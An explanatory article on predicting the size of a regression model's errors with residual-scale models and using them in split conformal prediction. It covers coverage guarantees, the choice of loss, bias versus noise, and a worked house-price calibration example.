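# Predicting a model's own errors: residual-scale models and adaptive intervals

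## Errors that differ from case to case

A residual-scale model is a regression model that predicts how large another model's errors will be. It is useful when the other model is accurate on some cases and poor on others, and the features of a case help predict which. For each case it returns a positive number, in the same units as the quantity being predicted, which can widen or narrow the interval around the prediction. That number can also help in choosing which cases to get true answers for. Both uses build on split conformal prediction, which makes intervals using only a sorted list of past errors.

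A model that predicts house prices takes the features x of a house (floor area, age, district) and returns an estimate f(x) of its sale price y. The model f is called the predictor. Its residual on a case is y − f(x), which is positive when the house sells for more than the estimate. The absolute residual |y − f(x)| is the size of the error, regardless of sign. A house that has sold is a labelled case because its sale price y is on record, while a house still on the market has features but no label.

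Errors are homoscedastic if their typical size is the same for every case, and heteroscedastic if it differs from case to case. For example, a model that predicts home prices will probably be close for one of two hundred near-identical flats, but may be far off for a converted windmill. Part of the difference comes from the prices, since buyers disagree more about what a windmill is worth. The rest comes from the model, which had few windmills to learn from. A prediction interval has to be wide enough to account for both sources of error.

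### Two kinds of interval and two kinds of coverage

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value of one new case with a stated probability. By convention that probability is 1 − α, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. The intervals in this section have the form f(x) ± q, with half-width q.

A confidence interval is a range meant to contain a fixed unknown quantity of a population, such as the average sale price in a city. Regression courses introduce it alongside the prediction interval. Penn State's *Lesson 8*, for example, uses a confidence interval for the mean response at a given x and a prediction interval for a single new observation there. Ten thousand sales pin down an average price very tightly, but they don't reduce the variation among individual prices. As data accumulate, the confidence interval therefore keeps shrinking, while the prediction interval levels off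 at a width set by the scatter of individual cases.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the truth. The usual target is marginal coverage, which is coverage over all cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write it as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the interval for a new case with features X and true value Y. The probability averages over easy and hard cases. Conditional coverage is coverage among cases of one kind, such as the windmills.

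Prediction intervals can have high overall coverage and still fail completely on some kind of case. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the intervals always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, they meet a 90% overall coverage target exactly.

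Coverage also means little unless width is considered, because an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the true value. The practical aim is therefore to reach the stated coverage with intervals as narrow as possible.

### The constant-width interval, step by step

*Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) described the method now called split conformal prediction. Its simplest form has four steps.

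1. Fit the predictor on one part of the labelled cases, then freeze it.
2. Take the remaining n labelled cases, the calibration data, and compute the absolute residual |y − f(x)| on each.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and pick the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For any new case, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

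With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest absolute residual. Papadopoulos and colleagues used 99 calibration cases in an experiment on Boston house values, which ranged from 5 to 50 thousand. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 90% intervals from one version of their predictor had a median width of 9.6 thousand. In a split with that width, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 4.8 thousand, whether the estimate is 8 thousand or 45 thousand.

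The calibration cases must not be used for fitting. A flexible predictor fits its training cases closely, so its residuals are smaller on those cases than on new ones. Intervals built from training residuals can therefore "grossly undercover", as Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*.

### Why the ranking guarantees overall coverage

The guarantee needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single population satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite list. Exchangeable cases don't have to be independent. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example of adding the same random shift to independent, identically distributed quantities. The shift makes the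 results depend on one another, but their joint distribution is still the same in any order. Exchangeability fails when cases differ according to their position, as when the calibration cases come from last year's market and the new case from this year's.

Adding the new case to the n calibration cases gives n + 1 absolute residuals, one of them still unknown. Papadopoulos and colleagues imagine that the data arise in two stages, first as an unordered collection of n + 1 cases and then through a random shuffle that decides which of them is the new one. The frozen predictor is applied in the same way to every case, so the new case's absolute residual has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank from smallest to largest.

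The interval contains the true value exactly when the new absolute residual is no larger than q. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration residual, this happens (leaving ties aside) exactly when the new residual ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1, which has probability k/(n + 1). Step 3 sets k to the smallest whole number that makes this probability at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration cases, the fraction is 90/100, so coverage is exactly 90%. With 100 cases, the 90th smallest error would give only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule takes the 91st, which gives 90.1%. With eight cases, the rule requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist. Lei and colleagues then set q to infinity, which makes the interval valid but uninformative. A finite 90% interval of this kind needs at least nine past errors.

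Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are not much wider than overall coverage requires. The argument doesn't require an accurate predictor or normally distributed errors. A bad predictor has large calibration residuals, which make q large.

The 90% probability averages over draws of the calibration data as well as draws of the new case. Someone who calibrates once and keeps using the same q gets a fixed coverage that is a little above or below 90%, without knowing which. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution when cases are drawn independently from one population and there are no ties. For 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration cases, they note, coverage is typically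 between 88% and 92%.

Heteroscedastic errors don't violate exchangeability, even though some cases are harder than others. Before anyone looks at the features, every position in the sequence is equally likely to hold a hard case, so the ranking argument still holds. But once we know that the new case is a windmill, its absolute residual is no longer equally likely to have each rank among a calibration set made mostly of flats. High ranks become more likely, and the 90% coverage rate no longer applies to that case.

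### One width for two groups

An artificial example, which later sections also use, shows how large the effect can be. The predictor's errors are normally distributed with mean 0, but their standard deviation is 1 for half of the cases (the easy ones) and 3 for the other half (the hard ones). A case's group can be identified from its features, but the constant-width interval does not use this information.

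With a very large calibration set, q settles at the value that contains 90% of all the errors together. Writing Z for a standard normal variable, it solves

½ · P(|Z| ≤ q) + ½ · P(|Z| ≤ q/3) = 0.9,

and the solution is q ≈ 3.85. For an easy case that is 3.85 standard deviations, which practically no error exceeds. For a hard case it is only 1.28 standard deviations, and one error in five is larger.

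| Group | Share of cases | Standard deviation of error | Coverage of f(x) ± 3.85 | Half-width that would cover 90% of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1 | 99.99% | 1.64 |
| Hard | 50% | 3 | 80% | 4.93 |

The constant interval is thus the wrong width for both groups. It is more than twice as wide as easy cases need and too narrow for hard cases. Of 1,000 new cases, about 100 will fall outside their intervals, and nearly all of them will be hard. Because half the cases are easy and almost none of those are misses, the miss rate among hard cases must be about 20% for the overall rate to be 10%.

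Coverage of the hard cases is even lower when they are rarer. If they make up a tenth of the population instead of half, q drops to about 1.93 because most of the calibration cases are easy. Coverage is then about 95% for the easy cases and about 48% for the hard ones. Overall coverage remains 90%, so a user who checks only that figure will not notice the problem.

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023) open *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* with a similar example. Two samples follow the same trend, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other, and the target coverage is 80%. The standard intervals meet the target overall, but they contain every point of the less noisy sample and only 60% of the noisier one. In their judgement, the difficult regions are usually the ones that matter most in practice.

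The size of the errors can also vary gradually from case to case, without distinct groups. Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with a single feature x running from 0 to 2π and noise whose standard deviation grew in proportion to x, from zero to almost 1. They fitted a smooth curve to half of the cases and calibrated a 90% band of constant width on the other half. The band contained 89.7% of the true values in 5,000 new draws, but it covered too many of the cases with small x and too few of those with large x.

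When the errors are homoscedastic, a single half-width is still right for every case, and Lei and colleagues call a constant width desirable in that situation. Dewolf and colleagues say the method in effect assumes that the user already knows the errors are homoscedastic. If that assumption is false, the guarantee of overall coverage still holds, but a 90% interval can't be read the way most people would like to read it, as meaning that *this* prediction has a 90% chance of being within the stated range.

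### A second model for the size of the error

In the two-group example, each case's group is known, so each group could have its own half-width. Real data rarely come with such a label. How hard a house's price is to predict depends on age, location, size and many other features, in unknown combinations. But the absolute residual is available for every labelled case, so a second regression model, the residual-scale model s(x), can learn to predict it from the features.

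The proposal is as old as the split method. Papadopoulos and colleagues noted that their intervals had the same length for every test case. They suggested fitting a second regression to the logarithm of the absolute error and making each interval's length proportional to the predicted error. Angelopoulos and Bates describe modeling |y − f(x)| directly. They caution that such a model is often poor in practice, so adding its output to the prediction and subtracting it does not guarantee coverage. The calibration step is therefore still needed, but it ranks errors relative to their predicted size instead of raw errors.

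Besides setting the widths of prediction intervals, s(x) can be used to decide which cases to label when labels are expensive and the goal is a confidence interval for an average. In the two-group example, the hard half of the cases accounts for nine-tenths of the total squared error, so labeling a hard case corrects far more, on average, than labeling an easy one. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) train a model of |f(x) − y| for this purpose and label a case with higher probability when the model predicts a larger error.

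## What a model of absolute residuals learns

A residual-scale model is trained on the absolute residuals of labelled cases, preferably cases not used to fit the predictor. A single absolute residual may be far from the typical error for that kind of case. For example, if the predictor happens to price a windmill correctly, the absolute residual is near zero, as it would be for a flat that is easy to price. Because the regression pools cases with similar features, s(x) summarises the distribution of |Y − f(X)| near x. The training loss determines which summary s(x) provides.

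### Mean or median

Squared loss gives the mean. For cases with features x, the average of (|Y − f(x)| − c)² equals the variance of the absolute residual, which doesn't depend on c, plus the squared distance between c and the mean absolute residual. The best c is therefore the mean. With enough data and a flexible enough model,

s(x) = E[ |Y − f(X)| given X = x ].

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe this as the usual choice of scale for adaptive intervals.

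The constant prediction c that minimizes absolute loss is the median of the absolute residuals. Raising c slightly increases the loss on every case whose absolute residual is below c and decreases it by the same amount on every case above, so the loss stops falling once half of the cases lie on each side. Quantile regression weights the two sides unequally to estimate other quantiles.

For normal errors centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute residual, which squared loss targets, is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ. The median, which absolute loss targets, is about 0.67σ. In the two-group example, where σ is 1 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones, squared loss gives values of 0.80 and 2.39, and absolute loss gives 0.67 and 2.02. With either loss, the value for hard cases is three times the value for easy ones. When errors differ only in spread from case to case, the choice of loss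 changes s(x) only by a constant factor, which calibration can correct.

### Absolute, squared and log residuals

Statisticians were regressing absolute residuals on features decades before conformal prediction, at first to check a model's assumptions. Herbert Glejser proposed such a check in 1969. According to R Documentation's *Glejser Test for Heteroskedasticity in a Linear Regression Model*, the test regresses the original model's absolute residuals on the variables that the analyst suspects of affecting the error variance, or on the original model's explanatory variables. If these variables explain more of the absolute residuals than chance plausibly would, the analyst rejects the assumption of constant variance.

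Later work treated the fitted error size as useful in itself. Davidian and Carroll (1986), in *Variance Function Estimation*, pointed out that engineers often need to know how far off a prediction for a new case is likely to be. They showed that most methods then in use were regressions on some transformation of the absolute residuals, mainly the absolute residual itself, its square or its logarithm.

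The table below compares the results from these targets, converted back to the units of y. Each of the last two columns is an example with ten similar cases, one of which has an unusual error.

| Target and loss | What the model learns | Normal errors, standard deviation 1 | Nine errors of size 1, one of 20 | Nine errors of size 1, one of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual, squared loss | Mean | 0.80 | 2.90 | 0.90 |
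| Absolute residual, absolute loss | Median | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared residual, squared loss | Root mean square | 1.00 | 6.40 | 0.95 |
| Log absolute residual, squared loss | Geometric mean | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

One large error can dominate the squared residuals. Taking logs instead gives near-zero errors too much influence, because their logs are large negative numbers. A near-zero error is weak evidence that a case is easy, since even a poor predictor is sometimes almost exactly right. Papadopoulos and colleagues' original proposal has this weakness because it fits a regression to the log of the absolute error. Davidian and Carroll suggest trimming the smallest few percent of absolute residuals before taking logs.

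Davidian and Carroll also compared the precision of each target in large samples, assuming a parametric formula for the scale and symmetric errors. When errors are exactly normal, squares are best. Absolute residuals lose 12% of the efficiency, so they need about 14% more data for the same precision, and logs lose 59%, so they need about two and a half times as much. With double exponential (Laplace) errors, which have heavier tails, absolute residuals are 25% more efficient than squares. Two bad observations in 1,000 are enough to cancel the advantage of squares over absolute residuals in otherwise normal data, and further contamination reverses the ranking. These figures don't transfer exactly to boosted trees or neural networks, but squaring makes any model sensitive to large errors, so the absolute residual is a sensible default.

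A residual-scale model also has to return positive numbers, because a negative half-width is meaningless and dividing an error by a value near zero makes the scaled error very large. A random forest averages past absolute residuals, so it can't return a negative value, but a linear model or boosted trees can. Modeling the log of the absolute residual and exponentiating guarantees a positive output, as does ending a neural network with an exponential. It is also common to add a small constant to s(x). Romano and colleagues, who had rescaled y to have a mean absolute value of 1, added a constant of 1 and found that the intervals were considerably better than without it.

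However, Dewolf and colleagues warn that the constant causes a strong bias when it is large relative to the true scale. In the two-group example, adding 1 turns 0.80 and 2.39 into 1.80 and 3.39, so the value for the hard cases is less than twice that for the easy ones, instead of about three times.

### From mean error to half-width

For errors centred on zero with a mean absolute error of 10, the half-width that contains 90% of them is about 20.6 if they are normal and 23.0 if they are Laplace. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the half-width is 1.645σ and the mean absolute error is 0.798σ, a ratio of 2.06. For Laplace errors with mean absolute error m, the probability that an error exceeds t in size is exp(−t/m). Setting this to 0.1 gives t = m·ln 10, or 2.30m.

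The factor depends on the shape of the errors and the coverage target. Errors spread evenly between two limits need a factor of only 1.80 for 90% coverage. At 99% coverage, the normal and Laplace factors are further apart, at 3.23 and 4.61. A user who knew the shape could multiply s(x) by the right constant. In practice the shape is unknown, which is one reason to estimate the factor from calibration data.

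No single factor is right if the shape of the error distribution changes from case to case. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (Cabezas, Otto and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the mean absolute deviation is the same for every x while the quantiles of the absolute error vary. Even a perfect estimate of the mean absolute deviation is then constant, so scaling by it doesn't adapt the intervals.

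### Bias and noise in one number

A predictor can be wrong because outcomes vary among cases with the same features, or because its estimate is off-centre. Write μ(x) for the average true value among cases with features x and σ²(x) for the variance around that average. The mean squared error at x is then

E[(Y − f(x))² given X = x] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))².

The first term is noise, and the second is the square of the predictor's bias at x. Bias here includes any gap between the frozen predictor and the true average, whether it comes from an overly simple model or an unlucky training sample. The residual-scale model learns only the combined effect.

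Taking absolute values of the residuals discards their sign, which is needed to correct a biased prediction. If the true value for some kind of case is always exactly f(x) + 3, every absolute residual is 3, and a perfect residual-scale model returns s(x) = 3. The interval f(x) ± 3 has width 6, and the truth is always at its upper end. A regression on the signed residuals would return +3, and adding that to the prediction would remove the error. The residual-scale model also returns s(x) = 3 for a predictor that always overestimates by 3, and for one that is right on average but has normal noise with standard deviation 3.76, which no correction can remove.

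Mean absolute error doesn't separate into bias and noise as neatly as mean squared error does. Adding normal noise of standard deviation 1 to the biased case raises the mean squared error from 9 to 10, but the mean absolute error stays at 3.00 to two decimal places, because nearly all the residuals are still positive and the noise averages out.

A prediction interval has to allow for both bias and noise, but someone deciding where more training data would help needs to tell them apart. In *DEUP* (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction), Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) train an error predictor with squared loss on out-of-sample errors, then subtract an estimate of the noise. When the error is a squared residual, the remainder estimates the squared bias, which more data or a better model could reduce.

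The noise estimate has to come from another source. If an experimenter can observe several outcomes for the same x, as with repeated biological assays, their variance estimates σ²(x), unaffected by the predictor's bias. However, Davidian and Carroll calculate that, for normal data with two observations per x, the variances within pairs are half as efficient as squared residuals for estimating the scale. That comparison assumes the model of the mean is correct. Otherwise, the squared residuals would include bias as well as noise. Repeats may also be unavailable, since a house, for example, usually sells only once under given conditions. When there are no repeats, Lahlou and colleagues use the whole predicted error as a cautious substitute for the reducible part.

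### Other signals of uncertainty

Several other quantities can vary from case to case and look like a predicted error size. The closest relative is the second output of a mean-and-variance network, which predicts both a mean μ̂(x) and a standard deviation σ̂(x). Training usually maximises a normal likelihood, which amounts to minimising the average of

log σ̂(x) + (y − μ̂(x))² / (2σ̂(x)²).

The first term penalises a σ̂ that is larger than the errors require, and the second penalises one that is too small for them. Dewolf and colleagues give the resulting 90% interval as μ̂(x) ± 1.645·σ̂(x), assuming the outcomes are normally distributed.

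The same likelihood can also train a scale for an existing predictor. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Berta and colleagues, 2025) allows for both arrangements, and replaces the single scale with a learned covariance matrix when there are several outputs. With the predictor frozen, the best σ̂(x) is the root mean square error around f(x), bias included, which is also what a regression on squared residuals learns. A Laplace likelihood would lead to the mean absolute residual instead. When a network learns the mean and the scale together, it can reduce the penalty for a poor fit on hard cases by raising σ̂, because the loss divides the squared error by σ̂². Those cases then have less influence on the mean. A separate residual-scale model cannot affect the predictor in this way.

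Disagreement in an ensemble is a different kind of measure, the variance among the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. If five networks all predict 10 and the true value is 13, the variance is zero but the error is 3. Lahlou and colleagues stress that disagreement does not capture bias that the members share. It does not capture noise either, since the members can agree on the average price of a windmill while actual prices vary widely around it. In the paper's test, which involved predicting how strongly two cancer drugs reinforce each other, the ensemble consistently understated the errors, while the directly trained error predictor had the right order of magnitude.

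Distance from the training data can identify inputs unlike any the predictor was trained on, and computing it requires no labels for the new cases. But unfamiliarity is only one cause of error. The predictor may extrapolate well to a remote case that follows a simple trend, and it may still make a large error on a case surrounded by training examples if the outcome is very noisy.

An error model can use these signals as inputs. Lahlou and colleagues give theirs an estimate of the density of the training data around a case and the variance of an ensemble or similar model. In one experiment they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, and tested it on a mix of these photographs and pictures of house numbers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.43 for their method, 0.38 for ensemble disagreement and 0.29 for an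 approximation that needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of one network. These results favour learning from observed errors, though a correlation of 0.43 means many cases are still misranked. On the simpler task of telling the two kinds of image apart, their method and the ensemble tied.

### When errors are predictable

Even a perfect residual-scale model will seem to fit badly, because it predicts the average size of the error and individual errors scatter widely around that average. In the two-group example, a model that returns exactly 0.80 and 2.39 explains only 26% of the variance of the absolute residuals, a correlation of 0.51. Lahlou and colleagues estimate the highest achievable correlation for their drug data by simulating normal errors with the predicted standard deviations and measuring the correlation between the predictions and the simulated errors. A low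 R² is therefore weak evidence against a residual-scale model. If errors are homoscedastic, the best possible R² is zero and s(x) should be constant.

A classifier's probabilities already give an estimate of its error, so a second model is useful only if it predicts the error better than that estimate does. Suppose a classifier gives probability p for a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0. If that probability is right, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p). In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove that a second model can predict the loss better than this formula only where the classifier's probabilities are systematically wrong.

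The reason is visible in an identity for squared loss:

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)(1 − 2p).

The first term is the classifier's own estimate of its loss. The second averages to zero over any group of cases where the outcome occurs at the rate p. Suppose a credit model gives a 20% risk of default to a group of borrowers of whom 40% default. Its own estimate of the loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but the actual average is 0.28. A loss model that learns 0.28 for this group also reveals the true default rate, because with p = 0.2 only a rate of 40% produces that loss. Changing the prediction to 40% reduces the average loss to 0.24.

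Probabilities are calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Multicalibration requires this within many subgroups as well, and multicalibration error is the size of the worst violation. Gollakota and colleagues define a loss model's advantage as how much it reduces the mean squared error in predicting the classifier's loss, compared with the classifier's own estimate. For losses between 0 and 1, they show that the multicalibration error for a matching set of tests is at least half the best advantage in a class of loss models, and at most the square root of the best advantage in a slightly larger class. A useful loss model can thus help correct the classifier, and a suitable violation can be used to build a useful loss model. The exception is a predicted probability of 0.5, where the squared loss is 0.25 whatever happens, so it can't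 be used to detect a wrong probability.

The experiments used data on credit defaults and bank marketing, with six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss model. Loss models had a larger advantage over classifiers with larger multicalibration error. The advantage was negligible, even within subgroups, for the classifiers that were already well calibrated (logistic regression, random forests and neural networks). *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same equivalence to classifiers that can abstain. How well these classifiers rank cases by risk of error depends on how well they can forecast their own mistakes.

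A good regression predictor can still make errors whose size is predictable. A probability for a yes-or-no outcome determines the outcome's whole distribution, and therefore the expected loss, but an estimated house price doesn't determine the spread of prices around it. In the two-group example, the predictor is right on average for both groups, so a residual-scale model has a lot to learn even though the estimate of the mean needs no correction. Gollakota and colleagues make a similar allowance for tasks such as image segmentation, where a model may not provide an estimate of its own loss.

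In regression, a predictable error size is a reason to look for an improvement to f. Regressing the signed residuals y − f(x) on the available features tests whether those features can supply one. If a pattern appears and holds up on new cases, adding it to f removes some of the bias, and the analyst should then refit s(x) to the smaller errors. If no such pattern appears, the remaining errors may still depend on something outside the features. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere and also has each patient's history. The history can help predict the model's errors and can also improve the diagnosis.

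## From a predicted error size to an interval

Suppose a residual-scale model predicts a typical error of 10 thousand for a flat and 50 thousand for a windmill. The simplest way to turn these numbers into intervals is to multiply each by a constant from the normal distribution:

f(x) ± z·s(x),

with z = 1.645 for 90% intervals. This interval contains the truth for 90% of cases of every kind if the errors are normal, the predictor is right on average at every x, and s(x) is exactly the standard deviation of the errors at x.

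If the errors are normal but s(x) is 20% too small, the coverage of a 90% interval falls to 81%. Almost the same thing happens when s(x) perfectly predicts the mean absolute residual but is used as the standard deviation, because the mean absolute residual is only 0.80 standard deviations.

Bias matters most when s(x) measures noise alone. With noise of standard deviation 1 and a bias of 1, the interval f(x) ± 1.645 covers 74% of cases. A scale equal to the root mean square error around f(x) includes the bias and raises coverage to 91%, but the interval is then 41% wider than it would need to be if f(x) had no bias.

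The shape of the error distribution matters mainly at high coverage targets. For Laplace errors whose standard deviation is known exactly, the normal constant gives 90.2% coverage at the 90% target. At the 99% target it gives 97.4%, so misses are 2.6 times as common as they should be.

Uncalibrated intervals sometimes work well. Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, used them as a baseline for predicting how much repeated stress a steel can withstand. A Gaussian process, which returns a standard deviation with each prediction, supplied both the estimate and the scale. The intervals met the 90% target overall across 50 random splits of the data. But Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014), in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, warn that 95% intervals from such models can contain the truth much less than 95% of the time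 when the models' assumptions are wrong. Checking the coverage requires labelled cases that neither model has seen, and anyone who has such cases can use them to set the multiplier directly.

### The calibrated method

The calibrated interval replaces z with a multiplier t calculated from past errors. This requires two separate parts of the calibration data, a scale split for training the residual-scale model and a threshold split of m cases for setting t.

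1. Fit the predictor f on its own training cases, then freeze it.
2. Compute the absolute residual |y − f(x)| for each case in the scale split. Train s to predict it from the features, make sure that s(x) is always positive, and freeze s.
3. For each case in the threshold split, compute the scaled residual |y − f(x)| / s(x).
4. Sort the m scaled residuals from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉. This is t. If k is larger than m, set t to infinity.
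5. For a new case, return the interval from f(x) − t·s(x) to f(x) + t·s(x).

A scaled residual of 2 means that the error was twice its predicted size. An error of 30 thousand gives a scaled residual of 3 on a flat with s(x) = 10 thousand, but 0.6 on a windmill with s(x) = 50 thousand. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman explain that they divide by the predicted size because an error of a given size is stranger on a case that should have been easier to predict.

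Only the relative sizes of the predictions s(x) affect the result. Doubling s(x) for every case halves every scaled residual and therefore t, so t·s(x) is unchanged. If s(x) is the same for all cases, the method reduces to the constant-width interval. Manna, Gu and colleagues (2025) use this property for insurance claims in *Distribution-Free Inference for LightGBM and GLM with Tweedie Loss*. One of their scales is, in theory, a power of the predicted claim times a dispersion constant, but they omit the constant because it is the same for every policy and cancels.

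Steps 1 to 4 happen once. After that, each new interval takes one evaluation of f and one of s, and changing the coverage target only requires reading the value at a different rank in the sorted list.

The interval is symmetric around f(x), so it can extend to impossible values. Papadopoulos and Haralambous (2023) had this problem in *Reliable Prediction Intervals with Regression Neural Networks*, where they predicted the number of electrons along a path through the upper atmosphere and some intervals extended below zero. They point out that cutting these intervals off at zero shortens them without causing any extra misses.

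### Why overall coverage holds

The proof is the ranking argument for the constant-width interval, applied to scaled residuals instead of raw ones. It starts by holding the predictor's training cases and the scale split fixed. The models f and s are then fixed functions, and so is the scaled residual

V(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / s(x).

Write V₁, …, Vₘ for the scaled residuals of the threshold cases and Vₘ₊₁ for that of the new case.

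1. The m + 1 cases are exchangeable, and the same function V applies to each of them. The m + 1 scaled residuals are therefore exchangeable as well.
2. Because s(x) is positive, the error |y − f(x)| is at most t·s(x) exactly when V(x, y) is at most t. The interval thus contains the true value exactly when Vₘ₊₁ ≤ t.
3. If there are no ties, the ranking argument gives this a probability of k/(m + 1). Since k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up,

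1 − α ≤ P(Y is in f(X) ± t·s(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

These bounds hold for every pair f and s that training could have produced, so they also hold on average over the training data. Papadopoulos and colleagues proved the lower bound in 2002 for a fixed training set. Lei and colleagues write the excess in the upper bound as 2/(n + 2) because their n counts the training half of the data as well as the threshold half.

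No step requires s to be accurate. If s returned 3 for the easy cases of the two-group example and 1 for the hard ones, overall coverage would still be 90%, although the intervals for the easy cases would be far too wide. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman conclude that a bad choice of score can make the intervals useless but can "never be misleading". Their conclusion holds only for overall coverage, not for coverage for windmills.

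The proof requires treating the threshold cases and the new case the same way. In the 2002 paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues allow each score to depend on its own case, on the training data, and on the threshold cases and new case together as an unordered collection. Romano and colleagues note, for example, that rescaling the data with means computed on the test cases would preserve exchangeability. Training s on the threshold labels would break the argument, because s would be fitted to the labels of those cases but not to the label of the new one.

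Tied scores can push coverage above the upper bound. Romano and colleagues saw this with a related method on two data sets of Facebook comment counts, where some of the intervals were too conservative. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend breaking ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores.

Measured coverage agrees closely with the theory. Romano and colleagues tested the scaled method on 11 data sets with a 90% target. Average coverage was 90.1% with ridge regression as the predictor and 89.95% with either random forests or neural networks. Papadopoulos and Haralambous used 999 cases to set the multiplier for the atmospheric data, which had more than 60,000 measurements. Their 90%, 95% and 99% intervals missed 9.7%, 4.9% and 1.0% of the true values.

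### A calculation with nine houses

The table shows a made-up threshold split of nine sales, with all amounts in thousands.

| Property | Estimate f(x) | Sale price y | Absolute residual | Predicted error s(x) | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 200 | 206 | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Flat | 210 | 188 | 22 | 10 | 2.20 |
| Flat | 190 | 192 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Flat | 220 | 229 | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
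| Terraced house | 310 | 286 | 24 | 20 | 1.20 |
| Terraced house | 340 | 374 | 34 | 20 | 1.70 |
| Terraced house | 300 | 308 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Farmhouse | 450 | 494 | 44 | 40 | 1.10 |
| Windmill | 500 | 580 | 80 | 50 | 1.60 |

The scaled residuals, in increasing order, are 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90, 1.10, 1.20, 1.60, 1.70 and 2.20. For a 90% target, k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so t is the largest of them, 2.20.

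A new flat with an estimate of 205 and a predicted error of 10 gets the interval 205 ± 22, or 183 to 227. A new windmill with an estimate of 480 and a predicted error of 50 gets 480 ± 110, or 370 to 590. The constant-width method would use the largest raw error, 80, for both, giving 125 to 285 for the flat and 400 to 560 for the windmill. The windmill in the table has the largest raw error, but t comes from a flat, because its error of 22 was more than twice what the residual-scale model predicted.

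With only nine cases, t is simply the largest scaled residual. If the flat with that residual had sold for 200 instead of 188, t would be 1.70 and every interval would be 23% narrower. Across sets of nine independent scaled residuals, the coverage of later intervals averages 90% with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and it has a 13% chance of being below 80%. Boruah had roughly 87 threshold cases, so the rule takes the 80th smallest scaled residual and the expected coverage is 80/88, or 90.9%. Papadopoulos and Haralambous chose threshold splits of 99, 299, 399 and 999 cases to avoid rounding at the usual coverage targets.

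The calculation can also go from an interval to a confidence level, as Papadopoulos and colleagues described in 2002. Suppose a buyer wants to know how likely an estimate is to be within 20 thousand of the price. For the new flat, 20 thousand is 2.0 times the predicted error. The eighth scaled residual in the list is the largest that doesn't exceed 2.0, so the confidence is 8/10, or 80%. For the new windmill, 20 thousand is 0.4 times the predicted error, which matches the second value in the list, so the confidence is 20%.

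### Two groups with a correct scale

In the two-group example, suppose s(x) is exactly the standard deviation of the errors, 1 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones. Dividing each error by its standard deviation gives a standard normal variable in both groups, so with a very large threshold split, t is very close to 1.645. The half-width is then about 1.645 for easy cases and 4.93 for hard ones, and coverage is about 90% in each group.

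The method still misses about 100 of every 1,000 new cases, but about 50 of those misses now come from each group, instead of nearly all coming from the hard one.

A scale that predicts the mean or median absolute residual leads to the same intervals, because t makes up the difference:

| What s(x) predicts | s(x), easy | s(x), hard | Multiplier t | Half-width, easy | Half-width, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
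| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 4.93 |
| Mean absolute residual | 0.80 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 1.64 | 4.93 |
| Median absolute residual | 0.67 | 2.02 | 2.44 | 1.64 | 4.93 |

With a correct scale, the scaled residuals have the same distribution in both groups, so t and each group's coverage don't depend on the mix of cases. This also protects overall coverage against some changes after calibration. If the share of hard cases rose from a half to nine-tenths, the new cases would no longer be exchangeable with the old ones. Overall coverage would remain at 90% with the correct scale, but would drop to 82% with the constant width.

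In this example, calibration gives the same multiplier as the normal formula. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman give a more general version of the argument for a nearest-neighbour predictor, which averages the outcomes of similar past cases. If outcomes are normal, with a mean and standard deviation that vary smoothly with x, and there is plenty of data, their calibrated interval is close to the standard normal one. Calibrating therefore loses little when the normal formula is right.

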